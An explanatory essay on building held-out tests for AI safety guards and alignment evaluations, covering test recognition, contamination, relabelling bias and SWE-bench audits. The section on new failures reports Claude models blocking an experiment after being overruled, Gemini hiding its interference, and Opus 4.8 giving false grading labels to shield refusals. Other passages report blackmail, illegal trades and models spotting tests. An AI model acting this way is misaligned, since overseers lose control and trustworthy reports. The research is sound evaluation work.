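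One of the tests has separate hypothetical and realistic prompts, so it can be used as a rough check on whether the models' behaviour changed or they only learned to recognise tests. If they only learned to recognise tests, their refusals should rise mainly on the hypothetical prompts. Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical prompts and 0.5 on the realistic ones, but Qwen3's rose by 15 points on both. No results from real use are available to show which explanation is right.

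The same question applies to Anthropic's training on documents about AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers added a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training in reasoning. In that stage, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, and another on the same number about AIs that chose the wrong one. A third copy skipped the stage.

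On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad ones scored lowest, as expected. This order did not hold on less similar tests. In conversations, both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy that was not trained on them, and the copy trained on bad examples scored highest on one test of concern for human well-being. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

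Stories about AIs misbehaving seem unlikely to improve a model's values, but they might make it more alert to the subject of AI safety, and therefore to tests of it. OpenAI raises this possibility but did not check for it. The blackmail test was an exception, because the copy trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. That agrees with Anthropic's result, but a developer who looked only at blackmail would have overestimated how far the training carried over. OpenAI's results don't contradict Anthropic's success with more varied material, because the two companies used different documents and models, and OpenAI did not follow the documents with safety training.

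### Rewording a published prompt

Researchers can rephrase a prompt to test whether a model has learned a rule or only a particular wording. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* did this with an insider trading scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 versions of different lengths and ran each 100 times on every model.

Familiarity with the published prompt seemed to make some models look worse. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85 percent of runs and Qwen 3 in about 31 percent. Both almost never did so with much shorter versions. Aithos suggests that the published prompt had entered these models' training data and made them more likely to make the trade when given it.

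The evidence that models misbehave more on the published prompt because they saw it in training is weak. Aithos inferred exposure from the models' dates and did not find the prompt in any training data. Claude Haiku 3, which should be too old to have seen it, also misbehaved most on the published prompt and versions of similar length. Qwen 3 failed about as often on reworded versions of similar length as on the original, so exact wording can't be the whole explanation. The published prompt may simply be unusually good at provoking the behaviour.

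Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, on the original scenario and on all 200 other versions, which Aithos takes as a sign that the model had learned the general rule. The same model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs in Anthropic's honeypots. Rewording a scenario can show that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the wording, but not how the model will act in a different kind of situation.

Training on examples of good behaviour can even increase misbehaviour in tests on the same subject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found this for all four models and all three pairs of subjects tested, while effects on other subjects were mostly small. After training on good examples about privacy, Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved in 31.2 percent of privacy tests, compared with 13 percent after training on examples about safety.

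### New failures after a perfect score

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues used new scenarios and found misbehaviour in Claude models that, according to Anthropic, never blackmail anyone in the old test. In one scenario, the model works for an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

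Claude models also gave false labels when grading other models. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. When told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of cases. It was wrong in only 3.3 percent when told that "compliant" labels would be used that way instead.

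These failures look different from blackmail because the models were mostly defending something they considered right. Stronger training in ethical reasoning might not prevent that and could even encourage it. The false labels are also a reason to be cautious about assessments in which one Claude model grades another, although Lynch and colleagues told the graders about the consequences, which an ordinary assessment may not do.

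The results show that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't extend to all conflicts between a model and its users, but not that Anthropic's training failed. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined some of them against Opus 4.5, so the rates don't represent ordinary use. The published rates also leave out Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Running those two models in the same scenarios would show whether the newer training had reduced this kind of misbehaviour, and whether Sonnet 4.5 does worse than Opus 4.5 outside the situations it was trained on.

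### An experiment that could settle it

A stronger experiment would add a third copy to the comparison proposed for the household guard. The developer would train one copy of a model on honeypots, another on the same amount of advice with equally careful responses, and the third on unrelated material. After the training had finished, outside researchers would write new scenarios that differ from the honeypots in structure as well as in detail. For example, a model might find a mistake in its own finished work that nobody else is likely to notice, with no threat of shutdown and no rival to defeat.

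As with the guard, if training on honeypots has changed more than the score, the copy trained on them should also beat the copy trained on unrelated material when both are tested on the new scenarios. The result would also show whether training on advice works better because advice is unlike the test or because its responses were better written.

The new scenarios must also be hard to recognise as tests. As *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains, a model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, or behave better if it realises someone is testing its alignment. Researchers can check for recognition by showing a model one record from a test and one from real use and asking which is the test, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes. If a model suspects a test equally often during tests and real work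 because the tasks are the same, the suspicion shouldn't bias the result.

Real conversations are a promising source of such scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as models do in real use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method had predicted the direction of the change in 84 percent of cases. However, its predicted rates could be badly wrong. For one type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

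Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to blackmail anyone, so this method would need adapting. Researchers could take records of real work by AI agents and change one detail to create an opportunity to misbehave, then check again whether models can spot the altered records.

They would also need many scenarios. Suppose the unrelated copy misbehaves in 22 percent of the new scenarios and the honeypot copy in 15 percent, the difference Kutasov and colleagues first found on the old ones. With 20 independent scenarios per copy, the margin of error would be about 24 points. Reducing it to 7 points, just enough to detect the effect, would take about 235 scenarios per copy.

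## How to build a held-out test, and what passing it shows

A team can validly test its own system as long as neither the test's content nor its results have influenced that system. But the team's scenarios will probably share the team's blind spots, so even a carefully built and used test can show only how the system handles new scenarios of the kind the team can imagine.

### Building the test, step by step

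The household engineers should start by writing down the claim they want the test to support. "The guard catches at least 95 percent of English requests for help with poisoning, in styles it was not tuned on" is precise enough to test, while "the guard is safe" is not. The claim determines what they need to collect and how much of it. If they also want to claim that the guard rarely blocks harmless questions, they need harmless questions in the test.

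The claim also determines how the engineers divide the scenarios. A random split is enough if they only want to test new poisons in familiar kinds of request. To test new kinds of request, they have to keep all scenarios made from the same template on one side of the split. To test new attack methods or new subjects, such as requests in code or questions about fraud, they have to keep the whole attack family or subject out of development. Splits that hold out whole groups of scenarios usually give lower scores, so the engineers should choose a split before they see the scores.

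*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's SingGuard team, describes a split by template. The team built a guard that checks requests to AI agents and the agents' replies, and used language models to write both the training data and the main tests. For the tests, it used instructions and risk descriptions that it had not used for training, which makes it harder for the guard to succeed by recognising a template. But the training and test data were based on the same list of 185 kinds of risk, so they can share gaps, as WildGuard's could.

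Next, the engineers remove near-duplicates from either the test or the training data. SingGuard deleted test items that closely resembled training items. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which presents a small guard for Russian and English released in September 2026, deleted training items instead. It first compared texts by runs of four characters, but that rule would have removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidate training data. It switched to runs of three words, and for most of the data it removed only exact matches of whole messages, because a stricter rule had deleted too many harmless examples that shared a topic with harmful ones. A guard needs such examples to learn not to block every mention of drugs or weapons, so very thorough filtering can make the guard worse. Milder filtering leaves some overlap, which the engineers then have to measure.

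The engineers should settle the labels before they run the guard, using annotators who can't see its verdicts. The SingGuard team had seven language models vote on each item's label and required at least four to agree. Two of the seven had also labelled or checked the training data, and three belong to the Qwen family, which the guard is built on. If those three make the same mistake, only one more model has to make it for the wrong label to be accepted.

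SingGuard reports discarding ambiguous items, meaning those where neither "risky" nor "benign" gets four of the seven models' votes. But when all seven models vote, one side always gets at least four, so items that split the models four to three stay in the test. The rule can discard an item only if at least one model fails to give a usable answer. Publishing the vote counts would let readers see how much of the guard's score comes from contested items.

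Then the engineers freeze the guard, including its thresholds, instructions and the software that passes text to it. They can also publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The hashes would later prove that the guard, scenarios and labels hadn't changed, but not that nobody had looked at the test.

The testers run the test once or, if the guard's verdicts vary at random, average a number of runs they chose beforehand. They can check the test software by scoring the development set again in the same session, as the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team did. Its rerun matched 18 earlier figures to ten decimal places, so a software fault is unlikely to explain a surprising result on the new scenarios.

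The engineers should log every access to the test, including who saw what and which decision followed. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team kept no record of how often it consulted its development sets, and it accepts that its scores on them may be too high. With a log, readers would have known how much repeated use to allow for, although the log would not have corrected the scores.

Finally, they retire the test once its failures have guided a change to the system, and move the scenarios to the development set. AgentTrust's second benchmark reached this point with no published score from its first run. Testing another version of the system after a disappointing result also counts as a second use, even if nobody has read the failures.

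### A reserved set used once

The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team had four internal sets of scenarios. Three influenced which changes the team kept during development. It reserved the fourth before development began, ran the finished guard on it once, and made no changes afterwards.

The reserved set contains 156 conversations in Russian. In each one, a user tries to get round a model's safeguards and an assistant replies. The guard judged each request and each reply separately. Of the replies, 85 are harmful and 71 are safe. The table compares the results with those on two of the development sets, one the team built in Russian and one from Nvidia in English. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

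| Error | Reserved set | Russian development set | English development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 9.0% (5.4 to 14.5) | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| Harmful replies missed | 22.4% (14.8 to 32.3) | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Safe replies flagged | 56.3% (44.8 to 67.3) | 4.3% | 19.3% |

The guard missed 14 of the 156 requests, a slightly lower miss rate than on the development sets. But the reserved set has no harmless requests, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The result shows that the guard catches most attacks of this kind, but not how many harmless requests it would block.

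The result for safe replies is much worse. The guard flagged 40 of the 71, and even the lower end of the interval is far above the rates on both development sets. Anyone who had seen only the development results would have expected false alarms on 4 to 19 percent of safe replies. The team found this gap by testing on the reserved set, and published it.

The gap doesn't measure how much the team had tuned the guard to its development sets. The safe replies in the reserved set are unusual because the assistant stays in character during a role-play the attacker started. Some refuse the request and others go along with it harmlessly, and the guard flagged more than half of each kind. The guard may simply be less accurate on replies in this style.

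The team also tested replies in a different form from the one it recommends. It showed the guard each reply as if a user had written it, without the request that led to it. On the English development set, switching to the recommended form barely changed the overall score. Nobody has reported the same check on the reserved set, where the missing request might matter more, since a line spoken in character can look alarming out of context. Engineers who freeze a guard should also freeze the form in which it receives text, and test that form.

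The reserved set did influence the guard, because the team used its text to filter the training data. That filtering makes the training data less like the test, so it is more likely to lower the score than to raise it. A more serious problem is that the team doesn't know how much overlap remained, because it scanned 736,803 pieces of training text for overlap with its other test sets but not with the reserved set. The same filtering had left 21.3 percent overlap in the requests of the English development set. Remaining overlap could have helped the guard catch the attacks, but it is unlikely to have caused so many false alarms.

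### What an overlap audit can and can't settle

The audit found the most overlap in a separate set of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, of which the guard caught 99.9 percent. At least 27.1 percent of this set overlaps the training data, because the team had also trained the guard on data from the same source.

Copied prompts can't account for most of the score. The guard missed only four prompts in total, so it missed at most four of the roughly 3,200 that the scan didn't match. The team confirmed that removing the overlapping prompts changes the result by less than a tenth of a point. But the remaining prompts come from the same source, so tuning could have raised the score on them too, as it did on the half of MuSR that wasn't used for tuning. The team rightly says that the 99.9 percent isn't an independent estimate of how well the guard handles new attacks.

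The guard caught 88 percent of the same 4,417 prompts in English translation, 12 points less than in Russian. The scan found almost no overlap between the translation and the training data, but the difference may not come from familiarity with the Russian prompts. Qwen3Guard's smallest version, which is the same size as the guard, also did better in Russian, by 16 points, so the English prompts may just be harder to recognise. The scan also compares texts only within one language, so it would miss an English prompt whose Russian original was in the training data.

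Removing overlapping items can change what a test measures. In S-Eval, a public set of attacks, all the overlap found was in one category, which used well-known jailbreak wording. Deleting that category lowered the share of attacks the guard caught from 80.6 to 78.4 percent. Part of the drop may have come from removing attacks that were familiar to the guard, but the guard had caught 99.6 percent of the deleted category, so the remaining attacks were harder for it on average.

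The team's ranking of 35 guards shows a similar mixture. Each guard's overall score combines 19 groups of tests, three of which the team built. Two come from the Russian development set, and the third contains the prompt injections. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third with a score of 0.7432 on all 19 groups, but drops to fifth with 0.7153 when the team's own groups are excluded.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's drop of 0.028 overstates its advantage from being tested on its own team's groups, because the four guards that rank above it also lose between 0.001 and 0.017 when those groups are removed. The team's groups seem somewhat easier than the public ones for most of these guards. HiveTraceGuard-Pro still loses more than any of the four, which could be due to tuning, overlap or a real strength in Russian. A customer with mostly Russian users might care about that strength, but would need new Russian scenarios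 to confirm it.

### Consulting a held-out test more than once

A test that a team can use only once is expensive when the team releases often. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a team consult the same held-out test many times. The team uses its development set freely, but reaches the held-out test only through the algorithm, which treats each version of the system as follows:

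1. It calculates the version's score on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the development score. The team learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
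5. When the budget is empty, it stops answering.

Suppose the household engineers set a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 2. They see only the development score, the answer and the remaining budget.

| Version | Development score | Held-out score | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 3.6 | 90.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 4.5 | 87.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 4.9 | 94.0 | 1 |
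| 4 | 98.0 | 88.5 | 3.8 | 89.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | | No answer | 0 |

The engineers fitted versions 2 and 4 too closely to the development set, and the algorithm's answers show this. For version 3, the algorithm gives a score 4.5 points higher than the held-out score, because the gap happened to fall just below the noisy threshold. Revealing so little means accepting errors of about the size of the threshold. Version 5 is the best so far, but the engineers can't learn that from this test.

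The noise hides the effect of any single scenario, a property called differential privacy, so the engineers can't fit the guard to individual scenarios. Dwork and colleagues tried the algorithm, Thresholdout, on the random data described earlier, where a worthless classifier scored over 63 percent on an ordinary reused test. With 10,000 test items, a threshold of 4 points and noise of about 1 point, Thresholdout prevented this inflation. In another trial, where 20 of the variables did help predict the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

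A safety team with a few hundred scenarios would struggle to get the same protection. Each scenario counts for a third of a point in a test of 300 and a hundredth of a point in a test of 10,000, so hiding its effect on the score takes much more noise in the smaller test. If the engineers wanted their scores to stay within 5 points of the truth and set a budget of just one, the privacy condition in Dwork and colleagues' proof would require noise averaging about 13 points in a returned held-out score on 300 scenarios. The main noise in the comparison with the threshold would average more than 50 points, so the algorithm could hardly distinguish an overfitted version from a good one.

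The full guarantee requires even more scenarios. For 100 versions, a budget of one, 5-point accuracy and 95 percent confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 5.5 million, while using a fresh test for every version would take 165,900 in total. The researchers didn't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with less noise than the proof requires. A small team that also uses less noise may get some protection, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

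Thresholdout also doesn't show the team any failures. The household engineers want to read the requests their guard missed, but once they do, the noise no longer protects the test.

A simpler arrangement suits small teams better. Someone outside the development team runs each version on the test, tells the engineers only whether it reached the agreed score, and retires the test after the first pass. This follows from another of Dwork and colleagues' arguments, that short answers reveal little about a test. The engineers try again only if every answer so far has been no, so they could have written down in advance what they would try after each one. The formula for versions fixed in advance therefore applies, and ten attempts require 1,199 scenarios for 5-point accuracy with 95 percent confidence.

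### What a test with no failures proves

If a system fails on a share *p* of scenarios, the chance that it gets through *n* independent ones without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence, a team needs enough scenarios to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Kaur gives the results for several rates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Scenarios needed, with no failures |
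|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

All the scenarios used to measure a false negative rate must be harmful. A guard that faces a million attacks a year could pass the test of 29,956 scenarios and still let through almost 100 of those attacks. For harms that are both very rare and catastrophic, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

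To allow one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, the engineers need 473 scenarios instead of 299, and they have to choose the larger test in advance. If they planned on 299 and added 174 more only if they saw one failure, a guard with a true failure rate of 1 percent would have a 7.6 percent chance of passing, above the 5 percent they had promised.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many guards that meet the standard. A guard that fails on 0.5 percent of scenarios has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 scenarios without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to fail on fewer than about one scenario in 5,800. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the true rate is above 1 percent. If the engineers expect a few failures, they should plan a larger test that allows for some.

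These figures count independent scenarios, so prompts that share a template count for less than their number suggests, as do several replies to the same prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five replies to each. Four of the prompts led to a reply worse than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as the trials gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that do so. Using the 1,640 replies instead would give a narrower interval, but they aren't independent, since a prompt that produces one bad reply is more likely to produce another. The report doesn't give the number of bad replies, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

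Attackers who adapt as they go raise the same issue. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt. A repeat trial starts again with a different person or a different random starting point.

The bound applies only to the kind of scenario in the test. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught all 22 prompt injections in its reserved set, which rules out a miss rate above 12.7 percent for prompts like those. On the 4,417 Russian injections, four misses would rule out a rate above about 0.2 percent. The second bound is far tighter, but the guard was trained on material from the same source, so the first is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Neither bound covers injections hidden in web pages that are not passed to the guard, which the team excludes from its claims.

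Translation can make a test look larger than it is. The SingGuard team built another test from five public collections, partly to see how its guard handles prompts from other sources. The largest version of the guard scored 91.29 (F1) on it, while all versions scored at least 94 on the tests the team had written itself. The team produced the new test's 3,435 items by translating 562 English prompts into other languages. If the guard's results on translations of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,435 items carry about as much information as 970 independent ones. The true correlation could be lower, because the guard may fail in one language and succeed in another. The team could estimate it from its own results.

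### Who should hold the test

The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team kept its held-out set itself. This was cheap, and the team had full access to the guard and knew a good deal about Russian attacks. But it has kept the scenarios and evaluation code private, so outsiders have to trust its statement that it used the set only once. Both this team and the SingGuard team released their guards, so anyone can run new scenarios on either one without asking permission.

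A company can make an internal test more credible by assigning it to staff who didn't build the system. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. Separate staff are less likely to leave out hard questions, but they still work for the company and may share its definition of harm.

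An outside body can also keep the scenarios secret and test many systems on them. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat models, by hiding the official prompts and publishing separate practice prompts. Developers can't easily train on the official prompts, and every system takes the same test. But when an evaluator sends hidden prompts to a model on a company's servers, the company receives a copy, and the evaluator has to trust the company not to use it. A model may also learn the test's style from practice prompts written in the same way as the hidden ones. Even without seeing the hidden prompts, developers can tune a system to its scores on repeated submissions, so the outside body also has to limit submissions.

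Outside evaluators can write new scenarios after the developers have frozen the system, and they are less likely to share the developers' blind spots. But developers often give them limited access, which makes their tests less thorough. An evaluator who can only chat with a model may be unable to tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter is catching its bad replies.

The evaluators' skill matters too, because a clean result shows little if they would have missed the problem anyway. Kaur offers a way to calculate the result's value. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If they fail to break a system, the odds that it is acceptable rise ninefold. If they would break 85 percent of acceptable systems instead of 10, the odds rise by only half. These percentages are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to measure,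 especially for acceptable systems. Developers can estimate the percentage for unsafe systems by giving the evaluators a system with a known fault and seeing how often they find it. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such systems but almost never report the result.

The European Union expects developers of the most advanced models to use outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that these developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It asks them to carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. During development, they can run lighter evaluations that don't have to meet the code's detailed testing standards. This resembles the division between a development set, which a team can use as often as it likes, and a final test.

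According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless it has already been shown to be as safe as a comparable one or the developers can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This addresses the access problem directly. The second exemption is harder to judge, because it depends on how much effort counts as reasonable in a field with few qualified evaluators.

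An outside evaluator's test isn't held out if it uses a public benchmark that the developers have already tuned their model on. The code also covers only general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so the maker of a small guard would have no duty under it. The assessment of a larger model could still include a guard that protects it, since the code calls for developers to consider the other software around a model.

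Independence and expertise conflict mostly when one group does everything. The household engineers know which disguises have got past earlier versions of their guard, and pharmacists know which questions about doses are dangerous. Outside evaluators could interview both groups, write the scenarios themselves and have the pharmacists label them without seeing the guard's verdicts. The engineers would hand over the frozen guard and see the scenarios only after the evaluators had published the score. They could then study the failures and add them to the development set, and the evaluators would write a new test for the next version.

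## What explanations made after the results can establish

Once the outside evaluators publish their score, the household engineers will want to know why the guard failed where it did. They can describe the failures, propose a cause, and test that cause on new scenarios, but only the test supports a claim about how the guard will behave in future. Young's suggestion that guards had overfitted to public prompts, for example, is still a proposed cause.

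Suppose the evaluators' test contained 500 harmful prompts and the guard missed 40, of which 24 asked for help inside a story. To tell whether the guard did worse on stories, the engineers also have to look at the prompts it caught, because stories might make up 60 percent of the whole test, just as they make up 60 percent of the misses. If 150 of the 500 prompts were stories, the guard missed 16 percent of the stories and less than 5 percent of the rest, so it did worse on stories.

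The engineers may conclude that fiction distracts the guard, but the results would look the same if the evaluator who wrote the stories also picked more obscure poisons. Anyone who searches failures for common features will also find some patterns by luck. If an engineer checks 20 independent features that have no effect on failures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. To find out whether fiction causes the failures, the engineers need new requests, each written once as a story and once plainly.

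Comparisons between systems can similarly mislead when people study only one system's failures. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained several guards to state what a user wants before judging the prompt. At least one of three other versions got the right answer on 66 to 73 percent of the simplest version's errors, depending on the test. This count leaves out prompts that only the simplest version got right. If two equally accurate guards each make 100 errors and share half of them, each one "corrects" 50 of the other's errors while making 50 that the other doesn't.

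The three other versions scored higher overall, with average F1 scores of 0.809 to 0.836 compared with 0.792. For two of them, this gain depended on which of ten training runs the team picked, using separate validation data. Their averages over all ten runs were 0.795 and 0.786.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Some of a guard's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, so developers often review the errors and correct the labels. Rechecking labels only where the guard disagreed with them, as AgentTrust did in its error analysis, is one-sided relabelling.

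Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, each either safe or harmful. The guard gives the wrong verdict on 100, so its true accuracy is 90 percent. The answer key is wrong on 50 prompts, and the guard is also wrong on 30 of these. Because there are only two possible answers, the guard and the key agree on those 30, and the guard's mistakes are scored as correct. The table shows what happens when a perfect reviewer rechecks every disagreement.

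| Guard's verdict | Original label | Prompts | Counted before recheck | Counted after recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 880 | Correct | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Error | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | Error | Error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Correct | Correct |
| Score | | | 91% | 93% |

The reviewer made no mistakes and the key is now more accurate, but the score is further from the true 90 percent. After the recheck, the score is always too high by the share of prompts on which the guard and the key are both wrong. The recheck can raise the score but never lower it, because it only removes errors that were counted against the guard.

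If the guard and the labeller erred independently, they would share only about five errors. The score would then be 86 percent before the recheck and 90.5 percent after it, so the recheck would help. The harm from one-sided relabelling therefore depends on how many errors they share, which nobody can learn from the disagreements. Shared errors, like the household engineers' mistake about medicine doses, are most likely when the same team built the guard and wrote the key.

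One-sided relabelling can also favour one system over another. Suppose a rival guard has the same true accuracy of 90 percent, but its errors are unrelated to the labeller's. It would score about 86 percent on the original key, against the first guard's 91, and about 87.6 percent on the corrected key, against 93. The first guard's unfair lead would therefore grow slightly. The 30 wrong labels that remain all match the first guard's errors, so they count as correct answers for it.

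Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis and have used it widely to evaluate DNA tests for infections. A DNA test may find an infection that a laboratory culture missed, so researchers use a further test to settle the cases where the two results differ, and accept the matching results as correct. Defenders claimed that this usually gave less biased estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, than comparing the DNA test with culture alone.

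Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected that claim and used a published example to show that the method can substantially overestimate both sensitivity (the share of infected people whom a test detects) and specificity. He also argued that, in principle, a new test should not help decide who is really infected. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results determine which patients get the further test. The guard example suggests that the method can sometimes make an estimate more accurate, but that researchers can't tell when it has. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

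Researchers can still investigate disagreements without changing the score. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a product for detecting infections in joint fluid, ran additional tests on samples with conflicting results when enough fluid was left. It reported the findings but calculated the product's performance from the original comparison. A guard's developers could do the same by reporting the original score alongside a list of disputed labels.

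To estimate the guard's true accuracy, the household engineers also have to recheck some of the agreements. They could mix the 90 disagreements with a random 300 of the 910 agreements and give them to outside reviewers who see neither the labels nor the guard's verdicts. The reviewers should find about 10 shared errors among the 300, which implies about 30 among all 910. The guard's estimated accuracy would then be 90 percent, give or take 1.5 points. One reviewer would need 13 hours at two minutes per prompt.

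### What audits of selected items leave out

People who relabel a dataset often concentrate on difficult items, where they expect to find the most mistakes. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but the share of mistakes among those items is a poor estimate of the share in the rest of the data.

Ferrao and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, AIMS, from WildGuard's prompts. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the original training data, then selected other prompts whose average harm probability across the three classifiers was between 35 and 65 percent. Six students labelled the selected prompts without seeing the original labels. Their labels differed from the originals for 27.5 percent of the 1,275 prompts. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2 percent and from harmful to safe for 12.3 percent.

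The procedure that Ferrao and colleagues set out selected prompts on which the classifiers were uncertain, whether or not the classifiers agreed with the original labels. At one point they instead describe these prompts as a strong guard's errors, which would make AIMS a case of one-sided relabelling. Selecting by uncertainty is better than looking only at disagreements, but it still misses wrong labels that the classifiers reproduced with confidence. The classifiers had learned from the same labels, so they would probably be confident about any mistake the original labellers made consistently.

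The 27.5 percent of labels that changed may also include many close calls, not just mistakes in the original labels. When two of the students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55, which means they disagreed on roughly 22 percent of prompts if they used "safe" and "harmful" about equally often. The new labels differ from the old ones only slightly more often than that, and most prompts originally had a label from only one student.

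There is some evidence that the new labels are better overall. A guard trained with them had an average F1 of 0.811 on other data, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the same prompts with the original labels. That gain is small, and the confidence interval for another of the team's guards extends about 0.012 either side of its score, so it would take repeated training runs to show that the improvement is real.

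OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark raises the same problem of selection. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real faults in open-source software. A model is given a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. It passes if the changed code passes a set of automatic tests. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

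OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

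The 59.4 percent fault rate applies to tasks chosen because models failed them, not to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so choosing failed tasks raises the share of faulty tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16 percent of the full set, which is a better lower estimate. That is still well above the 5 to 10 percent that the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now marks the benchmark as flawed. The two estimates may define a fault differently.

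The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Few of these should have tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept wrong solutions should be more common among them than among the failures. Auditing only the failures is therefore likely to reveal faults that make models look worse than they are and miss faults that make them look better.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. According to LeadDev, they reviewed the code blind, with human-written changes known to be good mixed in.

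Fewer than half of the passes may be wrong, because maintainers may reject working code that is badly written or doesn't fit the project, and the AI agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. But the results show why the passes need checking too. Correcting only the tests that OpenAI found too strict would raise the models' scores, even if other tests were too lenient.

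### Looking for signs that a model has seen the test

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The reviewers may have misjudged how hard some were, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the solutions. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

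To test this suspicion, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions and tried to elicit what the other models had memorized, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models reproduced the original solution or distinctive wording for some tasks.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks or their solutions in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI states that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no figures. The questioning isn't enough to support its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure. New tasks of matching difficulty would be a better test.

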